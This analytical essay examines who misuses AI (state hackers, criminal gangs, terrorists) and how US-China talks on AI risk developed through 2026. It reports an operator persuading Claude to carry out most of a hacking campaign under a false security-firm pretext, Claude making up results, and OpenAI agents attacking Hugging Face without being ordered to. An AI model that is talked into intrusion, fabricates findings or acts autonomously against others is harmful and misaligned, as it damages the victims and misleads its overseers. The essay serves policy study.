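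The war in Ukraine made Russia a more urgent adversary for most member states. In March 2025 the Commission published a defence plan that described Russia as a fundamental threat and made military AI a priority. The AI Act, the EU's main AI law, does not cover military AI, so even this warning had little effect on it.

### Dependence on an ally

By 2025 European leaders were also worried about relying on the United States. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, reported to the Commission that the EU relied on foreign countries for more than 80% of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. The American diffusion rule of January 2025 would have given 10 EU countries almost unrestricted access to advanced chips while limiting imports to the other 17. The US government dropped the rule, but Europeans had seen that an ally could divide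 their single market. The withdrawal of Mythos and Fable in June 2026 gave them another reason to worry.

Europeans mainly feared that Washington would cut off their access to AI, not attack them with it, so this is not a misuse warning in the strict sense. The remedy is to build more in Europe. The Commission's AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 promised computing centres, data and training. According to the Elcano Royal Institute, the EU has since announced 19 "AI factories" and five much larger "gigafactories". For this to work, Europe needs enough capacity to manage if someone withholds chips or models, but it does not need to lead the world. Even that will be hard, because private investment in AI in the United States was more than five times Europe's in 2024.

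The EU also relaxed its rules to help its companies, while tightening those aimed at individual offenders. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) restates the Act's aims as the single market, health, safety and fundamental rights. According to the National Law Review, it postpones the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It also bans apps that make fake nude images of people, and it bans AI-made images of child sexual abuse, which Europol had been warning about for years.

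Officials have started to describe the Act as a security measure. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technological sovereignty, said it provided safeguards against "hostile actors" (Borak, 2026, *EU seeks to get ahead of AI risks with regulation, Virkkunen says*). Her remarks followed hacking incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic, and news that Russia was using autonomous AI in deadly drone attacks. The Act may help with hacking by making developers test and protect their models, but it can't do anything about Russian drones, because it excludes military uses and Russia's army has no reason to obey it.

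Pursuing technological sovereignty through open-weight models can also make terrorists harder to stop. *Beyond the binary*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, says the French company Mistral presents its open-weight models as a way for France to gain sovereignty in AI. Both a European hospital and a terrorist can keep running such a model once they have downloaded it, whatever the US government decides.

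## Who has misused AI so far

Most evidence on who has misused AI comes from companies that run models on their own servers and can see what users ask, because nobody can watch what a terrorist does with a downloaded model. The companies' reports mostly describe criminals and people working for governments. A few individuals have also consulted chatbots before bombings and shootings, but there is no public case of AI helping a terrorist to kill thousands.

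### Government hackers in the early reports

In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had closed accounts belonging to five hacking groups, two linked to China and one each to Russia, Iran and North Korea. The groups had used OpenAI's models for routine tasks such as translation, fixing code and reading up on targets, and the companies thought the groups had gained little.

Google reported in January 2025 that government-backed hackers from more than 20 countries had used its Gemini models, and that Iranian groups had used them most. It found that AI had made the hackers faster but had not given them new kinds of attack. By November 2025, Google had also seen Russian military hackers attack Ukraine with malware that queried a language model while it ran.

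The companies named states in these reports partly because of how they searched. Microsoft and Google already tracked government hacking groups and the technical traces each one left, so they could look for those groups among AI users. No such records exist for first-time fraudsters. The reports are fairly good evidence that state hackers were using AI, but poor evidence of their share of all misuse.

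### The campaign of November 2025

The best-known case is a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and blamed on a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Anthropic's model Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the hands-on work. The operators had persuaded Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms.

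Claude also made things up, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as secret discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. They relied mostly on free, publicly available hacking tools. Anthropic concluded that less experienced and poorer groups might now be able to run similar campaigns. The case therefore supports both kinds of warning, because a government put the attack together from a commercial model and free software, and a criminal gang could copy it.

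Anthropic does not explain how it concluded that the group was Chinese or worked for a state. Its report includes no technical traces that outsiders could check. The targets would interest a spy agency, and the group seems to have passed its access on to other teams, but a criminal who sells secrets might choose the same targets and also pass on access. Anthropic may have had good evidence that it kept private to protect its methods, as intelligence agencies do. Readers still have to trust the company, which had already been campaigning for tighter chip controls on China.

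### Criminals with the same tools

In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers both government and criminal cases from December 2025 to August 2026.

| Operator | Targets | Results |
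|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Email from at least eight organisations, and over 300,000 identity records from a North African agency |
| Chinese-speaking team that included two students | About 50 organisations | Personal data on students and citizens, and new flaws in security products |
| Suspected affiliates of the crime group ShinyHunters | Companies in several industries | Over a terabyte of data from one company, and access to an airline's records on tens of millions of passengers |
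| One French-speaking activist | 42 political and related organisations | Internal access to at least 14 |

The activist used Claude for a month through access stolen from paying customers, and built a website where anyone could look up people linked to a political movement. Anthropic concludes that state and criminal hackers now differ mainly in what they want rather than in how sophisticated they are. CyberScoop reported this as AI removing state hackers' skill advantage.

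These cases show only what each group did with the same commercial model, Claude, and a government's best hackers may not use it at all. The groups clearly had different aims. The Russian group spent days studying a stolen drone vision system, while the ShinyHunters affiliates looked for data to sell or hold to ransom. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' goals much but highly likely to increase their speed and scale.

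There are fewer figures on attackers as a whole. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It scores each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the user, the help Claude gave and the possible damage. The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. A user's technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28), accounting for about 8% of its variation.

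This supports the idea that amateurs now get serious help. But Guru and colleagues included only accounts with detailed records, and they say better detection may explain part of the rise. Most users were still preparing attacks, and only 54 of the 832 used Claude to move around inside a network they had broken into. The analysis doesn't separate governments from criminals, so it doesn't show which group is growing faster.

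In September 2026, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but attacks had not risen to match (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Two months later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using cheap open models or illegal resellers of closed ones, and none of the weaknesses they exploited were new.

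By number of victims, ordinary fraud may be the largest category of misuse. Anthropic found a Chinese company running more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as most of the people. In two weeks, at least 25,000 users talked to more than 4,700 invented characters. Such fraud is clearly harmful even if it doesn't threaten national security, but it gets little attention in warnings about AI misuse.

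### Operators who are hard to place

Several of the 2026 cases don't fit the description of either terrorists or rival states. The Chinese-speaking team collected material that would interest a government, and Anthropic calls the team's work espionage. But two of its members were undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. The team scanned foreign governments, but its hands-on break-ins mostly targeted victims inside China. Anthropic doesn't say that the Chinese state directed the team.

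A Russian team designing a swarm of attack drones claimed to have money from the defence ministry. Anthropic couldn't verify this and judged that the members were freelancers. In northern Yemen, a group of engineers used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. They test-fired one rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. The Houthi movement controls most of northern Yemen with Iranian support. If the engineers worked for the Houthis, they belonged to an armed group that governs territory, builds missiles and acts partly as Iran's proxy.

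The biological cases are the most surprising, because warnings about biology usually name terrorists. All five that Anthropic describes involve working scientists, most of them linked to state institutions or state-funded programmes. Their research could have helped with either medicines or weapons, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm. In a 30-day check of users linked to institutions in hostile states, the company found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Terrorists may be absent from the five cases because few try, or because Anthropic's filters, which it designed mainly to stop novices, turn them away early.

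Attribution is also getting harder. Investigators used to treat a sophisticated attack as a sign that a government was behind it, but Anthropic says this no longer works. Investigators can still use evidence such as language, choice of targets, account records and overlap with groups that others have followed. Anthropic used such evidence to link the Russian espionage group to one known as Midnight Blizzard. But an attacker can imitate some of these signs, or use a stolen account to make the activity look like the account owner's. Both tactics make it easier to stage the disguised attacks that Chan fears.

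### What terrorists have done with AI

Byman and Subrahmanian argue in their CSIS brief that terrorist groups tend to adopt technology that companies or armies have already proved. These groups have so far used AI mainly for propaganda and recruitment. The Islamic State's Afghan branch has reportedly trained its propagandists in AI since 2023, and it made fake news bulletins after its March 2024 attack on a Moscow concert hall. A group affiliated with al-Qaeda has offered AI workshops. AI makes propaganda cheaper and easier to translate, though most propaganda still fails to persuade anyone.

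Attackers have also asked chatbots for practical help. On January 1, 2025, a serving American special forces soldier shot himself in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel. The vehicle then exploded, injuring seven people. He had asked ChatGPT about explosives, and OpenAI said the chatbot's answers contained information already on the internet. That May, a man set off a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. Federal investigators said he had used an AI chat program to research explosives.

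Cases have since come from other countries. According to CSIS, Indian investigators say that the main suspect in a November 2025 bombing in Delhi, who had links to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch, learned about making a device from YouTube and ChatGPT. *Overlooking the obvious*, an opinion article in Breaking Defense, cites a study that found Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, using AI to plan attacks and design explosives. The article also mentions a Canadian school shooter who allegedly consulted ChatGPT before an attack in February 2026.

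It is hard to tell whether AI made any of these attacks worse. The Las Vegas attacker had years of military training, and the Delhi suspect had access to YouTube. To measure how much AI helped, investigators would need to know what each person would have managed with a search engine instead.

Breaking Defense argues that small gains in knowledge can lead to many deaths. It compares the Boston Marathon bombers, who learned from an al-Qaeda magazine, with the Oklahoma City bombers, who killed 168 people in 1995, and attributes most of the difference in deaths to knowledge and planning. The comparison gives the argument some support, but the Oklahoma City bombers had learned partly in the army, and a chatbot may be a poor substitute for army training.

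Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, break the danger into three parts:

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity.

Kempkey and colleagues think AI-assisted planning will probably increase both the number of attempted attacks and their chance of success. They are less sure about severity, because an attacker still has to carry out the plan in the physical world. They forecast only the direction of these changes, not their size, so the numbers in this example are invented. If AI led to 20% more attempts and made each attempt 25% more likely to succeed, expected harm would rise by half (1.2 × 1.25 = 1.5), even if no single attack were deadlier than before.

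They also show how much violent groups can learn without AI. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. They say armed groups have so far picked up only human skill from war zones.

### Whether AI makes novices dangerous

Controlled studies can test whether AI helps people plan attacks, which police files can't show, by comparing people who have AI with similar people who don't. In January 2024 RAND published a study in which 12 teams of three spent up to seven weeks planning an imaginary biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had a chatbot. Experts judged whether the plans could work and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. With so few teams, the study could have detected only a large effect, and it tested models from 2023.

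OpenAI ran a larger test at about the same time, with 50 biologists and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 made their answers slightly more accurate, but the difference could have been due to chance.

Later models gave more help with written plans. In May 2025 Anthropic gave small groups up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. Anthropic released the model with stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out a serious danger.

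However, someone with a good plan may still lack the skills to carry it out in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices attempted harmless laboratory tasks similar to those needed for working with viruses. Researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. AI did not help on the main measure: 5.2% of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the other group. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have slightly hindered novices or more than doubled their chance of success.

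The two results are consistent if AI supplies knowledge faster than manual skill, which is roughly what Byman and Subrahmanian expect. That is somewhat reassuring about lone attackers, but less so about trained scientists, who already have the manual skill. These studies also tested models that are now more than a year old. In September 2026, Anthropic said that its 2025 models had clearly been too weak to help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but that it could not give the same assurance about its current models.

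### An expert break-in for $168

Hacking requires no laboratory work, so testing what a model can do alone comes closer to measuring the danger. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on simulated company networks. It reports that in spring 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on one of these networks, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

The institute then built a much harder network called Zero Energy. Security designers had reviewed it, and nobody had deliberately planted a way in, according to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). On December 1 the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had broken in unaided on every attempt, at a median cost of $168 a run. It made 12 attempts, the quickest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack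 a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Twelve straight successes are plausible if the true success rate is 80%, but not if it is 50%. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

Real attackers would find it harder. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, no security staff were defending the network, and a setup error gave the model more initial access than the testers intended. In a different test, on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated hard but none of the most difficult ones, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

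Even if active defenders stopped 99 attempts in 100, an attacker would need only about 100 attempts on average to get in once, at a total cost of roughly $17,000. A ransomware gang could recover that from one small victim. Failed attempts would be a bigger problem for the gang than the cost because they warn the defenders, which is a reason to have people watch the network.

At these prices, skill and money give a state little advantage over a gang, but easier access to a model without safeguards still does. A government can build its own or steal one, while most gangs have to trick a commercial model or wait for an open-weight one. If open models still trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, a free equivalent of GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November 2026, would arrive between March and June 2027. The AI Security Institute cautions that its estimate of this gap doesn't predict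 whether open models will match the big jumps of 2026.

States also keep some advantages that AI doesn't provide. They have analysts who know which stolen documents matter, and police who won't arrest their hackers. They can wait years to use their access to a power grid, whereas a gang needs to make money sooner. A small group can now break into the same places as a state, but it is less able to turn a break-in into a lasting advantage.

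### Why the record can mislead

AI companies' reports cover only misuse by their own users. They don't cover attackers who run open-weight models on their own computers or armies that have their own AI, so they leave out some of the least visible criminals and the most capable states. The state hackers who do appear may be the careless ones, or those whose governments had no better AI to give them.

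The rules that companies enforce also affect whom they catch. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or Russia, so anyone using it there breaks the company's rules, whatever they use it for. In two of its biological cases, Anthropic banned the accounts for evading these regional limits, and its safety filter had let most of the research through. A scientist doing the same work in a permitted country would have been an ordinary customer. Users in rival states are therefore easier to find, and they appear in misuse reports more often than their share of harmful use would justify.

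Anthropic also says it chose its most notable cases rather than typical ones. Its report counts Chinese companies' copying of its models as misuse, including over 151 million exchanges that it attributes to Alibaba between May and July 2026. By volume, that would make Chinese companies by far the largest adversary, although copying a model is not in itself an attack.

The past is a weak guide to the risk of rare disasters. No AI-assisted attack has killed thousands in the four years since ChatGPT's release. If such attacks came at random at a steady rate, that would be strong evidence only against a rate above about three every four years. At a rate of one a decade, there would still be a 67% chance of four years without one. The past is an even weaker guide because models are improving.

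A rare event can also do more expected harm than many common ones. To use invented numbers, a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a plague that kills a million people amounts to 1,000 expected deaths a year, while 50 bombings that kill 15 people each cause 750. Counting past cases therefore makes terrorists with pathogens look unimportant until one succeeds.

The same is true of the worst fears about rival states. No government has yet used AI to disarm a nuclear power or make its rule permanent, and stolen emails are weak evidence that one could. The hacking cases show that Russian and Chinese operators are hostile and active, which few people doubted, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a lead in AI would let either state dominate other countries.

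## Whether a common enemy makes rivals cooperate

People who warn governments about terrorists, as the Brookings-Tsinghua essays do, expect a danger to every country to bring even rivals together. That expectation can be tested against the effort to keep nuclear weapons from terrorists after September 11, 2001, and against diplomacy over AI since 2023. Counts of past attacks can't test it, because they don't show how rival governments respond to such warnings.

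### Guarding uranium together

In February 2004 Abdul Qadeer Khan, the best-known scientist in Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme, confessed on television to passing bomb technology to other countries. His network had supplied Libya, Iran and North Korea through private companies and middlemen. The existing treaties bound only governments, so they barely covered these suppliers. On April 28 the UN Security Council voted 15 to 0 for Resolution 1540, which President George W. Bush had asked for the previous September. The resolution requires every country to refuse to help non-state actors who want nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to make such attempts a crime, and to guard its own materials, borders and exports.

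An early draft of the resolution encouraged countries to intercept suspicious shipments, but China made the sponsors drop the reference to interdiction as a condition of its support. Other governments feared that the United States would cite the resolution to justify another war like the one in Iraq, so Britain assured the council that it did not authorise enforcement against any state. The members could agree on duties that each would carry out at home, but not on what one country might do to another's ships. More than 180 countries have since reported on their laws to the committee that oversees the resolution, although the committee can't inspect or punish anyone.

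In July 2006 Bush and Vladimir Putin announced the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism. China was one of the first 13 members, and the initiative eventually grew to 89 countries. Members ran exercises and training courses and accepted eight principles, on matters such as accounting for nuclear material and detecting smugglers, but nothing in the initiative was binding.

President Barack Obama wanted to secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. He invited leaders from 47 countries to the first of four Nuclear Security Summits, held in Washington in April 2010. Leaders brought their own pledges, such as returning a research reactor's bomb-grade fuel to the country that had supplied it, and had until the next summit to fulfill them. By 2016, Obama said, countries had removed or secured more than 3.8 tons of uranium and plutonium, enough for about 150 weapons, from over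 50 facilities in 30 countries. Ukraine gave up the last of its bomb-grade uranium in March 2012, two years before Russia annexed Crimea.

That was only about 0.2% of the world's nearly 1,900 tons of weapons-usable material. But a terrorist would need only a few tens of kilograms, and the organisers went after badly guarded material first, so the percentage understates what the summits achieved. More than 80% of the world's total belonged to military programmes, which the summits left almost entirely alone. This probably helped governments to agree. A country that empties an old research reactor gives its rival no advantage, so *g*, the value of a lead in the game between two states, was close to zero.

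### The same fear as a case for war

The Bush administration had already used the fear of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction for a different purpose, to build its case against Iraq. In January 2002 Bush said that Iraq, Iran and North Korea could supply such weapons to terrorists. That October he warned that Iraq might decide "on any given day" to give a chemical or biological weapon to a terrorist group. In February 2003 his secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the UN Security Council of a "sinister nexus" between Iraq and al-Qaeda. American-led forces invaded Iraq the next month.

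After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles of the weapons, and the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks found no working partnership between Iraq and al-Qaeda. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies had judged that Saddam Hussein was unlikely to help terrorists attack the United States with such weapons unless he concluded that he could no longer prevent an American invasion. If they were right, the war made him more likely to give such weapons to terrorists.

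In Bush's warning, terrorists would carry out the attack and Iraq would supply the weapons, so he could call for action against Iraq. France, Russia and China refused to support the invasion, yet a year later all three voted for Resolution 1540, which rested on the same fear. The Security Council's members could unite behind the warning when that meant policing their own territory, but not when one of them used it to justify attacking another country.

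A warning about terrorists and AI could also lead to either cooperation or rivalry. Someone who fears that terrorists will download a Chinese open-weight model can ask China to help restrain its developers or treat China as the source of the danger. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came close to treating China as the source in November 2026, with his remark about "dangerous" Chinese models.

### What Russia's withdrawal ended

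Russia's foreign minister attended the summit in The Hague in March 2014, days after the annexation of Crimea. In November Russia said it would skip the 2016 summit, complaining that the hosts had given themselves special rights over the preparations. In December Russian officials told their American counterparts they no longer wanted help guarding most of Russia's nuclear material, work the two countries had shared for two decades. The United States had itself suspended some scientific exchanges with Russia that spring.

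Russia's withdrawal ended most of the practical work in the country with the world's largest stock of nuclear material. The summits stopped for a different reason, since Obama had intended the 2016 one to be the last. The Global Initiative stopped meeting after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

The terrorist threat had not receded in the meantime. In the summer of 2014, the Islamic State captured Mosul, Iraq, and seized nearly 40 kilograms of uranium compounds from the city's university, though international inspectors thought the material too low-grade to be a serious danger. In November 2015, Belgian police investigating the Paris attacks found secretly recorded video of a senior nuclear official's home. The United States and Russia still grew further apart in those years because of their quarrel over Ukraine, which suggests that fear of a common enemy had not been driving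 their cooperation.

Some cooperation did survive. In 2016 the United States and Russia moved the last of Poland's bomb-grade uranium to Russia. In late 2018, during the first year of President Trump's trade war with China, the United States, China and Russia helped move about a kilogram of bomb-grade uranium from a research reactor in Nigeria to China, which had supplied it. In November 2022, nine months into the full-scale war in Ukraine, the Security Council unanimously renewed the Resolution 1540 committee for ten years.

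Each of these tasks either concerned a single site in another country or required governments to act within their own borders. None gave a rival regular access to anything important. If AI is similar, parallel national rules on screening DNA orders are more likely to survive a crisis over Taiwan than an exchange of information about people who misuse models, because the exchange depends on the two sides continuing to trust each other.

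### Terrorists in Chinese documents

China's first major proposal on governing AI combined an offer to cooperate against terrorists with a complaint about American policy. In the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced on October 18, 2023, China called on countries to work together against the "misuse and malicious use" of AI by terrorists, "extreme forces" and international criminal gangs. It also opposed forming exclusive groups and obstructing other countries' development of AI. The United States had tightened its chip rules the day before.

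A Chinese standards committee's AI Safety Governance Framework warned in September 2024 that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to make or use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and could automate the search for software flaws in a wide range of targets. Both examples closely follow those in President Biden's Executive Order 14110, so the committee had probably read it.

Version 2.0, from September 2025, warns more explicitly that extremists and terrorists might use AI to learn how to make such weapons and get around existing controls. It also notes that criminals could use open foundation models to train harmful ones. Both versions are guidance rather than law, and neither has stopped Chinese companies from publishing powerful open-weight models.

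American and Chinese officials can agree that terrorists are dangerous but disagree about who is a terrorist. In 2002, when the United States wanted Chinese support after the September 11 attacks, it put the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur militant group, on a terrorist list. In 2020 it removed the group from a different terrorist list, saying there had been no credible evidence for more than a decade that the group still existed. China objected strongly. It has also used counterterrorism to justify its mass detention of Uyghurs.

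This is a problem for any plan to exchange information about people who misuse AI. An American company that passed on a Uyghur activist's prompts could put the activist's relatives in danger. The two governments might still share technical details without names, such as a new way past a model's safeguards. But leaving out names would lose much of the benefit, because a banned attacker could still open an account in the other country.

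### One text that China signed and one that it didn't

The Bletchley Declaration of November 1, 2023, which 28 countries and the European Union accepted, warned of "intentional misuse" of AI, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and of potentially catastrophic harm. It named no adversary and did not mention terrorists, criminals or non-state actors, though Rishi Sunak had named the first two in his speech the week before. China's signature therefore shows that it would join a statement about misuse in general, but is weak evidence that a common enemy brought it in.

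Ministers at the next summit, in Seoul, were more specific. On May 22, 2024, they warned of models that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing or using chemical or biological weapons. The United States, Britain, 25 other countries and the European Union signed the statement. China sent a delegation but did not sign.

If naming a shared enemy made it easier for rivals to agree, China should have preferred the Seoul statement. Its government did not explain why it didn't sign, but the passage on weapons was probably not the obstacle, because the Chinese framework released four months later contained a similar warning. The signatories also promised to develop common thresholds for severe risks, and they supported cooperation among national AI safety institutes, which China then lacked. China had also been absent from the leaders' session the day before. It may not have wanted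 to endorse a programme that other countries had designed.

| Text | United States | China | Who would misuse AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Not involved | Wrote it | Terrorists, extremists and international criminals |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Nobody named |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | Non-state actors |
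| Lima agreement, November 2024 | Agreed | Agreed | Not about misuse |
| Washington summit, September 2026 | Published its own account | Published its own account | Nobody named in either |

Both governments have named terrorists or other non-state actors in their own documents, but none of the texts on AI that both accepted names them. Both accepted the term "non-state actors" in Resolution 1540 in 2004, so the wording itself is not the obstacle.

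### Geneva, Lima and Busan

The United States and China criticized each other at their first official talks on AI, held in Geneva on May 14, 2024, a week before the Seoul meeting. The White House said afterwards that it had raised concerns about misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", and the Chinese foreign ministry said that it had protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry.

Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that November that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. The Chinese AI policy newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits this agreement to the Geneva talks. The agreement covered the two countries' own arsenals, so their first concrete agreement on AI came from fear of nuclear war with each other, not fear of terrorists.

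Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, 2025. The Chinese account listed AI, disease and money laundering as promising areas for cooperation. The American account of the results covered fentanyl, rare earths and soybeans. The two governments agreed to a truce in their trade war but did not formally discuss AI's risks.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump's visit to Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026 restarted the talks. China's foreign ministry announced that the presidents had agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, but gave no details of what it would cover. Only Bessent gave any, in his remark about keeping models from non-state actors. He also said the American lead in AI had made the talks possible, and according to Semafor he called the United States "the undisputed leader in the world".

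The different accounts were typical of the summit. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents it as a set of deals for American workers, farmers and industry. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, finds that both governments claimed "stability" but meant different things by it, which Liu calls a "mutually useful ambiguity". On AI, the ambiguity let Bessent tell Americans that the talks were about terrorists and criminals, and let China agree to them without accepting limits on the open-weight models that its companies publish.

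American senators disagreed about the talks, though not along party lines. The Republican James Lankford supported them, and the Democrat Andy Kim was open to them but wanted details. The Democrat Richard Blumenthal thought China would probably use them to steal intellectual property. None of the three mentioned terrorists in the comments Semafor printed. Blumenthal judged the plan by whether China could be trusted, and having a common enemy does not show that it can be.

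Chinese experts were more willing to discuss non-state actors than their government was. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University's CISS pointed out that AI gives such actors new means of attack in hacking and biology, and Xiao's colleague Sun Chenghao listed terrorist misuse among the risks the two countries should assess together. Xiao also wanted to discuss the danger that one country might mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack, and Sun also wanted to build on the Lima agreement about nuclear weapons.

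Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted the talks to cover cyberattacks and fraud, but said China would not let the United States define the rules alone. Cai also warned against making AI security "an all-purpose justification" for treating open-source models and scientific exchange as threats. China's government may have left non-state actors out of its announcement for a similar reason, since the most obvious way to keep strong models from criminals is to stop publishing them.

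Before the visit, Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) asked whether the summit could turn a "procedural breakthrough" into practical cooperation. The summit produced a promise to hold more talks.

### Washington, September 2026

Bessent had hoped the talks would begin within four to eight weeks, but the first session came after four months. He met Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's offices in New York on September 20, days before Xi's state visit to Washington (Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). Bessent still mentioned non-state actors afterwards. He told CNBC that he hoped for a common understanding of the main risks, including AI agents that escape control and non-state actors, both in general and in cyberspace, according to a Chinese-language report in the Hong Kong Economic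 Journal, *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*.

The non-state wording did not survive the week. Lonergan quotes what both governments published after the presidents met.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the dialogue | To exchange views on "risks and benefits" | To exchange views on risks and benefits, and "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" |
| Source of the danger | Nobody named | Nobody named |
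| Principle | None quoted | "AI must be kept under human control" |
| Next step | Another exchange by November | Another round in November |

The date in the Chinese column comes from *Urgent* (2026), a short bulletin from Xinhua, China's state news agency, which also reported the agreement on a channel for AI incidents. The American account calls the technology "super intelligence", while the Chinese account still calls it AI. According to CBS News, the White House said both leaders had accepted the American term.

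China's account comes closer to a misuse warning, but "misuse and abuse" could describe a terrorist making a virus, an American company withholding a model or the Pentagon choosing targets. Bessent had at least identified in May whom the two countries would be working against.

Lonergan describes the dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary arrangements like those the United States and the Soviet Union used to avoid going to war by mistake. They have no enforcement or verification, and they don't limit what either country builds. They are worth having because a false alarm could be disastrous. But they mainly address the danger that two rivals will misread each other, which would exist even without terrorists.

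### The missing November round

It's unclear whether the promised November round took place. In a speech on November 10, Bessent said that the presidents' next meeting, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, would advance the new dialogue. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes passages from the speech about guarding against "shared risks" and preventing "a misunderstanding between our two systems". He did not mention non-state actors in those passages.

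Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on November 19. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination on AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. It doesn't mention terrorists or a separate session of the AI dialogue. Five days later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article on what the two countries should discuss next, still described the round of talks as scheduled for November.

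The governments may have held a session without announcing it, or counted the presidents' meeting as the session. Either would contrast with the Board of Trade, which the two countries had agreed in May to create. China's commerce ministry announced that the board had held its first meeting by video on November 13 and that a group on farm trade would meet soon, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

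The main result on AI in Shenzhen was about its military use. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, and he insisted that this had "nothing to do with competition". As he described it, the agreement extends the Lima agreement from nuclear weapons to major military operations in general. The Chinese account has only the broader phrase about human control.

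Trump also told NBC that the two countries wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day he said he would not allow strong rules to control the technology. The two presidents expected to meet again in Miami in December.

### What else explains the talks

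Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview a month before the Beijing summit. Scholars at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading Chinese foreign policy institute, cited the model as evidence that AI was advancing fast enough to make its risks a global issue. The timing suggests that Mythos helped bring the governments together, but it's hard to tell whom it made them fear.

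Americans could worry that a criminal gang would get the Mythos model. China's more immediate problem was that American companies and agencies already had it and Chinese ones did not. Semafor cites a New York Times report that Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Beijing therefore had a reason to talk even if it thought no terrorist would ever use Mythos.

By September, accidents were also a concern. Bessent listed runaway agents ahead of non-state actors as a risk, and he blamed OpenAI's managers for an attack on Hugging Face by the company's AI agents. Nobody had ordered that attack, so it was not misuse. If such agents attacked a Chinese bank, Beijing would need to know quickly that Washington had not sent them. The incident channel is well suited to that problem, but less useful for stopping someone from making a virus.

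Bessent said Washington wanted to talk because of America's lead, while Chinese commentators, according to Asia Times (2026), thought America was afraid of losing that lead, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. Each explanation was flattering to the speaker's own country. Chinese models had been catching up with American ones, at least in hacking, when the talks revived. This makes it less likely that the talks depended on a comfortable American lead, but neither side has offered much evidence about the other's motives.

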